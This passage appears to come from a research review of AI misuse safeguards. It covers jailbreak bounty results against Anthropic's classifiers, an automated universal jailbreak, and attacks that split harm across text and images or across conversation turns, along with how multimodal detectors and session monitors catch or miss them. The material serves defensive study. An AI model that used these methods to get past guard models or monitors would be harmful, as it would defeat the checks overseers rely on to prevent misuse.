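| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
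| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

Four of the 13 attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. In the bounty programme, no attack on the cascade or the final system got all eight. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

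The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is less than half the old system's, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they found two. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Even the final system's interval includes the old rate.

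Together, the three newer systems give stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the newer ones would do this well only about one time in 22. But this comparison can't show how much reading the prompt and answer together helped, because Anthropic changed other things too. The new exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so it might have judged answers better even without the prompt. The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

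Anthropic also changed the bounty programme for the cascade and the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and paid more for universal attacks but less for partial ones. The samples probably made testers more effective, while the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged attacks that would have got answers to six or seven questions.

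The bounty programme also missed some attacks. In their conference abstract, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade as a production system and report that no attack in over 560,000 queries obtained all eight answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. They add in a footnote to the full paper that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find a universal jailbreak in the final system's smaller programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

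### Later tests

A separate test supports this caution. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack found a universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers using only information about whether the system blocked each attempt. The jailbreak raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and basic changes to the prompting increased the score to 68%. The attack used about 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

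That is almost as many queries as all the testers together sent to Anthropic's old system, so a low rate of vulnerabilities per query offers little protection against a cheap automated search. The attack still took months of research to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. UK AISI also notes that an ordinary account would probably be banned after so many flags.

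UK AISI's result suggests that a detector needs more than both sides of one exchange to resist an attacker who can keep trying, and UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. The result doesn't show that exchange classifiers fail against the attacks they were designed to stop, because UK AISI doesn't specify which generation of the classifiers it attacked, and its method didn't depend on splitting harm between the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its later model Claude Fable 5.

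A detector can also receive both the prompt and the answer and still base its verdict mostly on one of them. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a small open model to read the prompt and score each token of the answer. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers, where each pair shared a prompt but one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

The first version of the model flagged the harmful answer and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. It typically first flagged harmful answers 40 tokens before the harm began. It had learned to judge mainly by the prompt, which worked in training because about 98% of the harmful training answers were harmful from the first token.

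Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 106,043 further answers, about half of them harmful, pairing safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. They then averaged the copy's parameters with the original's, which raised the average F1 on six public benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives by 38%. The released model still missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones, though many of the benchmark examples are deliberately difficult.

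Averaging also undid some of the second round of training. In an earlier version of the experiment, the averaged model caught 47.6% of harm that began partway through an answer, while the copy caught 72.6%. But the copy's average F1 on the benchmarks was lower, at 76.3 compared with 81.0 for the averaged model.

Good results on matched pairs can be misleading too. An early set of extra training data raised accuracy on the pairs from 13.9% to 88% but improved F1 on the benchmarks by only 0.16. Different models had written the safe and harmful answers in that set, so the detector may have learned to recognise the models' writing styles. Lenin and colleagues therefore had the same model write both answers in each later pair.

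The test pairs from Lenin and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and change the answer. Output obfuscation needs the reverse test, in which the same innocent-looking answer follows two prompts, only one of which makes it harmful. A detector that reads only answers could pass the first test, and one that reads only prompts could pass the second, but a detector has to use both the prompt and the answer to pass both tests. Anthropic's exchange classifier began as an input classifier and had no special training for its new role, so results on both tests would reveal more about how it works than a count of successful jailbreaks.

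## Harm split between text and images

A photograph can change what a request means. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a mild example in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. A user photographs visibly spoiled food and asks how to prepare and serve it. The request would be harmless if the food were fresh, and the photograph would be harmless if the user only wanted a description of it. But an answer that explains how to serve the spoiled food could make somebody ill.

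When an image of fresh or spoiled food is paired with a request to describe or serve it, only the request to serve spoiled food is harmful. This is the same pattern as the two add-ons that could together leak private files, so a detector that reads only the text or only the image can reach an AUC of at most 5/6 if the four combinations are equally common. It is hard to tell how much better real detectors do when they read both, because a detector can pass many of the published tests by reading only one part.

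### Accidents and attacks

Somebody who asks how to serve spoiled food has probably not noticed the danger. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, describe a similar case in which a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains and attaches a photograph taken while standing on the track. They gave the question and photograph to two small vision-language models (language models that also accept images). Both models rated the scene as riskier than a view of a rail yard from above when asked to judge the danger, but when asked the user's question, they recommended camera settings and didn't mention the track.

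A user who doesn't realize what the text and image mean together needs a warning, and a filter that blocks the request without explanation doesn't give one. A deliberate attacker already knows what the combination means and uses the image to keep the revealing part out of the text. A warning makes no difference to an attacker, so the system has to refuse to help.

Zhang, Li and Lu (2025), in *CrossGuard*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful request between text and an image. They built a program that pairs openly harmful requests with harmless photographs and rewords each request so that its meaning depends on the photograph. The rewording raised the attacks' success rate from 9.8% to 70.4% against GPT-4o and from 9.0% to 44.4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model that accepts both text and images, the rate rose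 from 47.6% to 97.2%.

### How often models miss the combination

Several benchmarks isolate harm that appears only when text and image come together. SIUO, short for "safe inputs but unsafe output", has 167 handmade cases. HoliSafe is larger and covers every combination of safe and unsafe text with safe and unsafe images. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran four open models on both. The table gives the share of cases in which each model answered unsafely:

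| Model | SIUO | HoliSafe, both parts safe | HoliSafe, only image unsafe | HoliSafe, only text unsafe | HoliSafe, both parts unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 92.5% | 33.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 82.2% | 96.7% | 52.2% | 41.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7% | 79.5% | 92.2% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1% | 91.1% | 99.8% | 79.6% | 75.7% |

All four models did worse whenever the text was harmless, even if the image was openly unsafe, which suggests that their refusals depend mostly on the text. Larger models didn't reliably do better. On SIUO, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered unsafely 54.5% of the time, more often than the 8-billion version.

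Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to find out why the model gave them. In 37% of the answers, the model ignored the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without treating it as dangerous. For example, it identified a "mechanical item" as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its components. Better image recognition would therefore fix only a minority of these failures.

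In a pilot test, the model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% of the time when the image did. As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals of harmful text, refined it using 300 image-text pairs from another benchmark, and added it to the model's activity on every input. Unsafe answers on SIUO fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more often.

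Newer commercial models also miss many of these cases. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,087 image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 70.3% of them safely, Google's Gemini 3 Pro handled 66.6%, and the weakest model handled 36.2%. The benchmark is harder than a random sample of such pairs because, when Liu and colleagues adapted pairs from existing datasets, they kept only those that had led another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to give an unsafe or questionable answer.

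SPA-VL, a public dataset for safety training, has about 80,000 image-text pairs. Liu and colleagues checked the text with a guard model and the images with GPT-4o mini, and found only 40 pairs whose parts were harmless separately but could be harmful together. They had to rewrite or generate most of the other pairs they needed. A guard model trained on data like SPA-VL gets almost no examples of harm that depends on both parts. The figure of 40 in 80,000 doesn't show how rare such pairs are in ordinary use, though, because SPA-VL deliberately collects harmful requests.

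CSR-Bench partly separates accidents from attacks. Gemini 3 Pro was safe in 82.9% of cases that tested whether it noticed a hidden hazard, but in only 40.5% of those that tested whether it would give practical help with something harmful. When a request contained alarming words but the picture showed it was innocent, Gemini answered 93.4% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 63.1%, the lowest share of all 16 models. Qwen's lead in safety may therefore come from refusing more readily.

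For 13 of the models, Liu and colleagues also rewrote each picture and request as a single sentence. Twelve of these models answered safely more often when given the sentence, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of safe answers rose from 54.9% to 63.2%, so it still answered unsafely in more than a third of cases when text alone described the whole situation. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that models often detect a danger without classifying it as dangerous.

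*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tests how well models classify text and images separately and together. Models that were more than 90% accurate on text or images alone were only 20% to 55% accurate when they had to consider both together. In 34% of the errors, the model had classified both parts correctly when it saw them separately.

Asking a model to be less cautious is a poor remedy for over-refusal. Palaskar and colleagues changed the instructions for Gemini 1.5 and cut its refusal rate for borderline requests from 62.4% to 10.4%, but its refusal rate for unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%.

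### Benchmarks that one part can solve

A benchmark can contain text and images without testing whether a model uses both. In older benchmarks, the text often described the danger in the picture. *VLSBench* (2024) found that models could learn to pass such tests from text-only safety training, without learning to combine text and images.

Guijia Zhang, Hongbo Qiu and their colleagues looked for shortcuts in five public benchmarks (VSCBench, MSSBench, MOSSBench, VLGuard and MMSafeAware) and found that images alone predicted the labels in all of them. In three, a simple classifier that used only the distribution of colours in each image had AUCs of 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00. A perfect score on such a benchmark would therefore not show that a model had used the text of the request.

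VSCBench and MSSBench passed the colour test, with AUCs of about 0.59, but had another shortcut. In MSSBench, every photograph keeps the same label whichever request comes with it. Guijia Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. The models read the image before the request, and processing at each position can use only what came earlier, so activity at the image positions can't depend on the request. Probes that read only those positions still had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on photographs outside their training data.

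The team then trained other probes at a position after the request, once with the real request and once without it. On new photographs, including the request raised the AUC in only 4 of 16 comparisons, and by at most 0.017.

Reusing photographs can also make detectors look better than they are. When the team divided MSSBench by request, 58.5% of its cases shared a photograph with the training data, and an image-only probe on Qwen3-VL-8B had a recall of 88.0%. When they kept the photographs separate, recall fell to 29.9%.

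Barrios and Barrios found an even simpler shortcut in the chat portion of MSSBench. Calling every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe gives the right label 82.3% of the time. This rule was more accurate than four of the seven commercial models they ran on the same cases, and statistically level with two more. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, at 88.4%. On a corrected set of 88 matched pairs, where image size no longer helps, Opus 5.5 was 92.0% accurate, so its result didn't depend on the shortcut.

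Some benchmarks have the opposite weakness, in that models can score well from the text alone. When Barrios and Barrios removed the images from HoliSafe, the best of 14 open models still had an AUC of 0.914, and the median was 0.831. This is less surprising than the image-size result because HoliSafe also includes openly harmful requests. But a good overall score on HoliSafe is weak evidence that a model can handle cases in which the text and image are each safe on their own.

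### Crossing scenes with requests

To remove the image shortcut, Guijia Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, so a detector that reads only the image has an AUC of exactly 0.5. But the text alone was now enough to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUC of 0.9390 with the photographs and 0.9645 with a blank grey picture in their place. Leaving out requests that contained any of 80 hazard-related words didn't remove this text shortcut, because the phrasing still indicated which requests were harmful.

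The team's next test closed both shortcuts by using the pattern in the example of the spoiled dish. They built 600 groups from MSSBench, each crossing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to observe and a request to act. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. The score is the share of groups in which a probe ranks that combination first. As with the add-ons, a detector that reads only one part can't score above 0.500. The table gives the results for probes partway through each model:

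| What the probe reads | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Text only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Image and text, encoded separately and joined | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Image and text, processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

The last row shows that the models' internal activity contains information about both the scene and the request. It is tempting to conclude that the models understand how the two relate, but the row above gives a reason for doubt. For that row, the team ran each model on the image alone and on the text alone, then joined the two resulting lists of numbers end to end. A linear probe on the joined list calculates

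z = w₁ · h_image + w₂ · h_text + b

where h_image and h_text are the two lists and w₁, w₂ and b are learned in training. This is an image score plus a text score, and the effect of the image on the total is the same whatever the text says.

Adding separate scores for the image and the text is enough to pass this test. If a hazardous scene scores one point and a request to act scores another, the four combinations total 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the unsafe combination scores highest. Processing the two parts together improved on addition by only 2.8 and 7.1 percentage points. A stricter test would use cases that addition can't solve, such as the mismatched medicine doses described earlier. The photograph could show a child's or an adult's medicine, and the request could ask about giving it to a child or an adult.

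The result suggests that a developer who already has separate text and image detectors might catch much of this harm by sharing their scores, without building a new joint model. But a general harm score from each detector would not be enough. The text detector would have to recognise that a request involves acting on the scene, even though that is not suspicious by itself.

The control also has weaknesses that could inflate the scores. The requests to observe came from only eight templates, and the team didn't test the probes on new ones. The photographs came from MSSBench, where Barrios and Barrios found that image size predicts the label. A probe might therefore score well by combining a familiar phrase with a superficial image feature.

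Guijia Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the models used this information in their answers. At the last layer they examined, just before the models begin to answer, the score for processing both parts together fell to 0.831 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.556 for SmolVLM2, both lower than the scores for separately encoded parts at the same layer. Information that a probe can find halfway through a model may be harder to find by the time the model starts to answer.

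The team also tested whether probes worked on data from a new source. They used image-only probes for practical screening because the request had added nothing on the public benchmarks. Probes trained on VSCBench and tested on MSSBench, or the reverse, had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 when trained and tested on the same benchmark. A threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless cases in MSSBench flagged 55% to 79.5% of harmless cases in VSCBench. Resetting the threshold corrected the false-positive rate but left average recall at 6.4% to 14.4%, because the probes no longer reliably ranked harmful cases above harmless ones.

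High accuracy on one of these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a guard model understands text and images jointly. A convincing test would use each text and each image in both harmful and harmless pairs, so that neither part alone is enough to classify the pair. It would also take its photographs and phrasing from a source the guard model hasn't seen.

### Safe concepts that make an unsafe picture

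An image generator can produce a harmful picture from a prompt that combines two harmless concepts. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 51 pairs of concepts, such as a child and an arcade, which together can suggest underage gambling. They combined the concepts in 5,851 prompts written in ordinary language, without trying to disguise the request.

The models that followed instructions best produced the most unsafe pictures. FLUX.1 drew both concepts 99.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its pictures showed the unsafe combination. The older Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced such pictures for only 41.5% of prompts, mainly because it left out at least one concept more than half the time. When it drew both, 85.3% of the results were unsafe. When OpenAI's GPT-image-2 drew both concepts from a text prompt, the picture was unsafe 95.8% of the time. The figure was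 77.2% when it merged two harmless images and 73.1% when it added one concept to an image of the other.

These rates depend on what counts as unsafe. An automated classifier judged the pictures, and some pairs are open to interpretation. For example, a pair involving children in an arcade may be harmless, since most children in arcades are only playing games. Three experts checked the dataset, and their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

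Chaoshuo Zhang and colleagues then tested filters on unsafe pictures from FLUX.1 and a smaller number of safe ones. The false-positive rates below follow from the precision and accuracy that they report:

| Filter | What it reads | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1% | About 35% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.9% | About 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.9% | About 1% |
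| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.7% | About 1% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.5% | About 1% |
| nsfw-I | Picture | 0.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Prompt and picture | 92.1% | About 35% |

The text filter also flagged about a third of the harmless cases, which makes its high recall less impressive. The image filters rarely raised false alarms but missed about half or more of the unsafe pictures. Combining NSFW-T with Q16 gave a recall of 92.1%, almost exactly what would result from flagging every case that either filter flags if their errors were independent, but it kept the text filter's false alarms.

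The prompt named both concepts and the picture showed both, so each kind of filter received all the evidence it needed. Training could therefore help, as it could for detectors of different harm categories that all receive the same request. After the team trained MultiHeaded on half of the data, its recall on the other half rose from 21.5% to 90.6%, but prompts for the same 51 pairs appeared in both halves. When the test used only pairs absent from training, recall was 68.3% and about half of the filter's flags were wrong. PerspectiveVision's recall similarly fell from 84.9% on pairs used in training to 69.9% on new ones.

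Removing the concepts from the generator doesn't work well either, because people have good reasons to draw them. On SDXL, another version of Stable Diffusion, the most effective of nine removal methods raised the share of prompts that didn't produce an unsafe combination from 22.8% to 44.6%. It also reduced the model's success at drawing unrelated concepts from 88.5% to 71.4%.

### CrossGuard

Existing datasets contain few image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination, so Zhang, Li and Lu used their rewording program to generate training data for a joint detector called CrossGuard. The detector is a version of the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B that reads the image and text together and classifies them as safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Its training data also includes openly harmful pairs from two existing datasets and harmless questions about images from the general dataset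 VQAv2.

On SIUO, which was not in the training data, 5.4% of attacks got past CrossGuard, compared with 89.8% for Llama Guard 3 Vision and 81.4% for JailDAM, both existing guard models. Without the generated data, 60.3% got past CrossGuard, so most of the improvement came from examples of this kind of harm. SIUO is small, so 5.4% is only nine cases, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 10%.

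SIUO also contains no harmless cases, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it. To check for over-refusal, Xu Zhang and colleagues used MMBench, a set of ordinary questions about images, and CrossGuard let most of them through. But these questions also differ from attacks in subject and style, and CrossGuard might have learned to rely on those differences, especially as its harmless training examples were also ordinary questions about images. A more informative test would use harmless pairs that closely resemble the harmful ones, such as the same request with a photograph of fresh food.

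### FlowGuard

FlowGuard, which Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) present in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, needs no examples of attacks. It looks for unusual ways in which text and image affect the main model. For each input, it runs the main model three times, on the text alone, on the image with a neutral request to describe it, and on both together. Each run gives a set of probabilities for the first token of the answer. FlowGuard summarises the three sets in four numbers:

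- Image influence = KL(P_both ‖ P_text)
- Text influence = KL(P_both ‖ P_image)
- Agreement = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image)
- Synergy = (H(P_text) + H(P_image))/2 − H(P_both)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and JSD is a symmetrical version of it that runs from 0 to 1. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the model's uncertainty is 3 bits with the text alone, 2 bits with the image alone and 1 bit with both, the synergy is 1.5. Combining harmless text and images usually makes the model more certain, but attacks can make it less certain, which makes the synergy negative.

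An anomaly detector learns what these numbers normally look like from 10,000 harmless VQAv2 pairs, then flags inputs that look different. Yeon and colleagues tested three attacks that use both text and images on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with harmful requests from three benchmarks. The attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time without a defence, 9% to 28% with Llama Guard 4, and 8% to 9% with FlowGuard.

These attacks use altered images or replace words with visual codes, so it makes sense that the model combines their parts in an unusual way. It should combine a question about spoiled food and an ordinary photograph of it normally. Yet FlowGuard reduced harmful answers to VLSU's unaltered unsafe pairs from 36.8% to 3.1%. It may have detected something about the harm, or only that these pairs differ from the everyday questions in its training data.

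The tests for over-refusal are evidence against the second explanation. MOSSBench contains harmless requests that look sensitive. FlowGuard lowered the main model's accuracy on them from 82.1% to 79.5%, while Llama Guard 4 lowered it to 74.8%. Comparing safe and unsafe pairs that share a photograph or a request would give a clearer answer.

FlowGuard's overall false-positive rate was 2.4%, while Anthropic's final system for checking prompts and answers refused 0.05% of production traffic. The two figures come from very different inputs, but a developer with many users would probably need to reduce FlowGuard's rate or use it only to select inputs for a second check. FlowGuard takes about 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 2.3 seconds for Llama Guard 4.

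Yeon and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the model who tried to keep the four numbers looking normal. FlowGuard's AUC fell from 0.94 to as low as 0.78 before this restriction made the attack itself fail. At an AUC of 0.78, FlowGuard would miss many attacks at a false-positive rate users would accept, so it is weaker against an adaptive attacker than in the main results.

Neither detector has been shown to handle audio or video. Xu Zhang and colleagues leave open whether CrossGuard would work for other media, and FlowGuard's four numbers compare only one text with one image. Yeon and colleagues say the method would need to be extended for several images. A video contains many images and often speech, so a detector might have to combine a spoken sentence with something that appeared on screen a minute earlier.

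## Harm spread over the turns of one session

A text conversation can pose the same difficulty as a long video, because the meaning of a message may depend on another sent twenty turns earlier, and a stateless detector never reads the two together. The problem is worse when the model works as an agent, because each request leads to actions, such as creating an account or sending an email, whose effects add up.

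### How a session becomes harmful

In a gradual jailbreak, the attacker starts with harmless messages and leads the model towards an answer it would have refused at the start. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced an early example, Crescendo, which had high success rates against every public chatbot tested. *The Salami Slicing Threat* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of about 90% for a later attack in which no single message is openly harmful.

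A decomposition attack can also take place within one session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) distinguishes it from a gradual jailbreak, whose later messages are recognisably harmful. A decomposition attack needs no recognisably harmful message, as long as the agent completes each subtask without connecting it to the others.

Defences that work against single-message attacks may not work against attacks spread over a conversation. Circuit breakers, for example, train a model to break off its answer when its internal activity resembles the activity behind harmful answers. Earlier work found that they cut the success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8% on average, but *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against them. A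 language model judged which attacks succeeded, and its judgements sometimes differed from the researchers' own.

Models from 2026 vary widely in how well they resist multi-turn attacks. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran an automated attack of up to five turns on 159 harmful tasks. It succeeded 13.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.5% against the older Llama 3.3 70B. The most effective way of continuing the attack for five more turns raised these rates to 33.9%, 63.5% and 95.6%.

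Many of these attacks didn't need the whole conversation. Wei and colleagues took successful attacks, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest to the model in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get equally far. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the second message alone, so that message contained all the text a detector would have needed to read. The attacker may have used the first turn mainly to work out what to ask next. Later messages are less likely to be enough on their own in decomposition attacks, where each request contributes a different piece of the work.

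### Cumulative query auditing

Yihao Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called cumulative query auditing. Whenever the user sends a message, the system joins it to all the user's earlier messages and gives the combined text to a language model, which can be the chatbot itself. If that model classifies the combined text as harmful, the system refuses. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the latest message.

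Suppose a chatbot refuses any message that adds more than 5 points of harm to a conversation, and an attacker sends messages that add 2 points each. The chatbot never refuses, although the total passes 5 with the third message. Cumulative auditing relies on the assumption that

H(p₁, …, pₙ) ≈ h₁ + … + hₙ

where hₖ is the harm that message k adds to the conversation before it, and H is the harm of all n messages read together as one request. If this holds, an auditor with the same threshold of 5 will refuse at the third message. Zhang and colleagues prove that the defence then stops any attack of this kind, but they acknowledge that the assumption may fail in real conversations, for instance when the subject drifts.

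They tested the defence with GPT-4o as both chatbot and auditor, on 100 kinds of misuse. The table also gives their results for a filter in which GPT-4 checked each message separately:

| Attack | Success with no defence | With a filter on each message | With cumulative auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salami slicing | 87% | 84% | 48% |
| Salami slicing, adaptive version | 91% | Not reported | 65% |
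| Crescendo | 64% | 42% | 38% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 54% | Not reported | 19% |

Reading the messages together helped a great deal against salami slicing, but it beat the ordinary filter by only four points against Crescendo, possibly because the auditor reads only the user's messages, while Crescendo builds on the model's replies. An exchange classifier would at least read both the messages and the replies.

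According to the abstract, the defence blocks at least 44.8% of salami slicing attacks. That figure is the relative fall in their success rate, from 87% to 48%. The success rate of the adaptive version, which adjusts to the model's replies, fell by only 28.6% in relative terms, so it still succeeded almost two-thirds of the time.

To check for over-refusal, the team ran 52 harmless requests through the same five-turn process, and the system refused none of them. With so few requests, the true false-positive rate could still be around 5%. Harmless requests that resembled attacks would also have been a harder test than ordinary ones.

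### DecomposedHarm and the sequential monitor

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for studying decomposition attacks. The tasks cover agent work, image generation and question answering, and each has a version split into harmless-looking subtasks. On GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average.

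The team's defence is a sequential monitor, a small language model that runs alongside the main one. Starting with the second request, it reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. If the probability crosses a threshold, the system stops the session. For a task split into seven requests, the monitor makes up to six checks.

With a carefully written prompt, the monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and it cut costs by 90% and delays by 50%.

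An attacker might try to hide the pattern by mixing in harmless, unrelated tasks. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested sequences in which every second request was such a task. This made the attacks harder to recognise, but the team reports that the monitor remained robust, even when they combined the extra tasks with automated red-teaming. They conclude that guarding against decomposition attacks is "surprisingly easy".

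That conclusion depends partly on how the monitor was scored. Each harmful sequence is labeled with the request at which the goal becomes achievable, and a flag at or before that request counts as a success. A flag at the first check therefore gets full credit, even if the monitor reacted only to a suspicious topic, before there was enough evidence to tell where the requests were leading.

### The harm window

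Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark that also measures whether a monitor flags a session at the right time. It has about 6,200 traces, which are records of sessions between a user, an agent and the agent's tools. Of these, 1,165 are ordinary decomposition traces, half of them harmful, and 582 are harmful decomposition traces with unrelated requests mixed in. In another 1,644, the agent eventually refuses. The remaining 2,828 concern prompt injection, for example through a malicious email.

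The decomposition requests come from DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls, so the agent never acted on a real system.

For each harmful trace, the team defined a harm window. It opens at the first message in which the agent commits to doing something concretely harmful, and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. If the opening message is number E, the closing one is number X and the monitor's first flag is on message t, the monitor gets credit when

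E ≤ t ≤ X

One trace in the benchmark has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71. At message 14, the agent drafts a deceptive email to a company's staff, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. It later collects passwords from the replies and logs in. At message 67, it commits to mailing stolen financial data to the attacker, which it sends at message 68. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag on the draft is too early, because an unsent draft does no damage, and a first flag at message 71 is too late.

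The window starts with the agent's actions because a request does no harm until the agent acts on it. Finding that starting point takes judgment. Claude Opus 5 chose it for the decomposition traces without access to the original labels. A model from another company repeated the work on 40 traces and picked exactly the same message in 27.

### One message or the whole session

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Four of them, all running on Gemma 4, cover the main differences:

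- The message monitor reads only the agent's latest message and rates how harmful the action in it is.
- The content monitor reads the whole session so far and rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together.
- The action monitor also reads the whole session so far, but rates only the agent's latest action.
- The quote monitor first picks out suspicious quotes from the session, then rates the agent from the quotes and the user's first message.

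Each monitor gives scores from 1 to 10, and a session counts as flagged if any score reaches the threshold. For recall and timing, the team used thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions:

| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
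| Content | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold | – |
| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quote | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The message monitor reads only one step at a time, yet it reached an AUC of 0.904 on decomposition attacks. This suggests that some steps looked harmful on their own, although these attacks are usually described as a series of harmless-looking steps.

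One explanation is that many of the steps were themselves harmful. In 312 of 512 ordinary decomposition traces, the agent did something concretely harmful before it committed to the final goal, even though the user's requests may have looked innocent. Claude Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action in another 105 traces, some of which had unrelated requests mixed in. These are closer to a pure compositional attack, but the team left them out of the recall and timing figures because they have no harm window.

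A detector that reads only one part does badly when harmless users often need the same part. The harmless sessions in this benchmark often start with the same kind of research as the harmful ones, but are otherwise ordinary tasks. A message monitor would probably do worse if the harmless and harmful sessions shared more steps, as an authorised penetration tester's work and a criminal's do.

Monitors still did better with more context. The fairest comparison is between the message and action monitors, because both rate the agent's latest action and they differ mainly in how much they read. The message monitor missed 21.6% of harmful decomposition traces, while the action monitor, which reads the whole session, missed 5.7%. The action monitor also had a higher AUC on all nine models that ran both, by 0.023 to 0.066. Mixing in unrelated requests made little difference, lowering recall by 1 to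 5 percentage points and changing AUC by at most 0.012.

But extra context only helps a monitor that can use it. On prompt injection, the smallest model in the study, with 2 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.814 with the whole session and 0.848 with one message. Length can be a problem for more capable monitors too. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes tests of seven monitors on a different oversight task, in sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict this. The decomposition traces in the Oxford benchmark average about 30 to 40 messages, so they provide little evidence about monitoring an agent that works for days.

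### Content and actions

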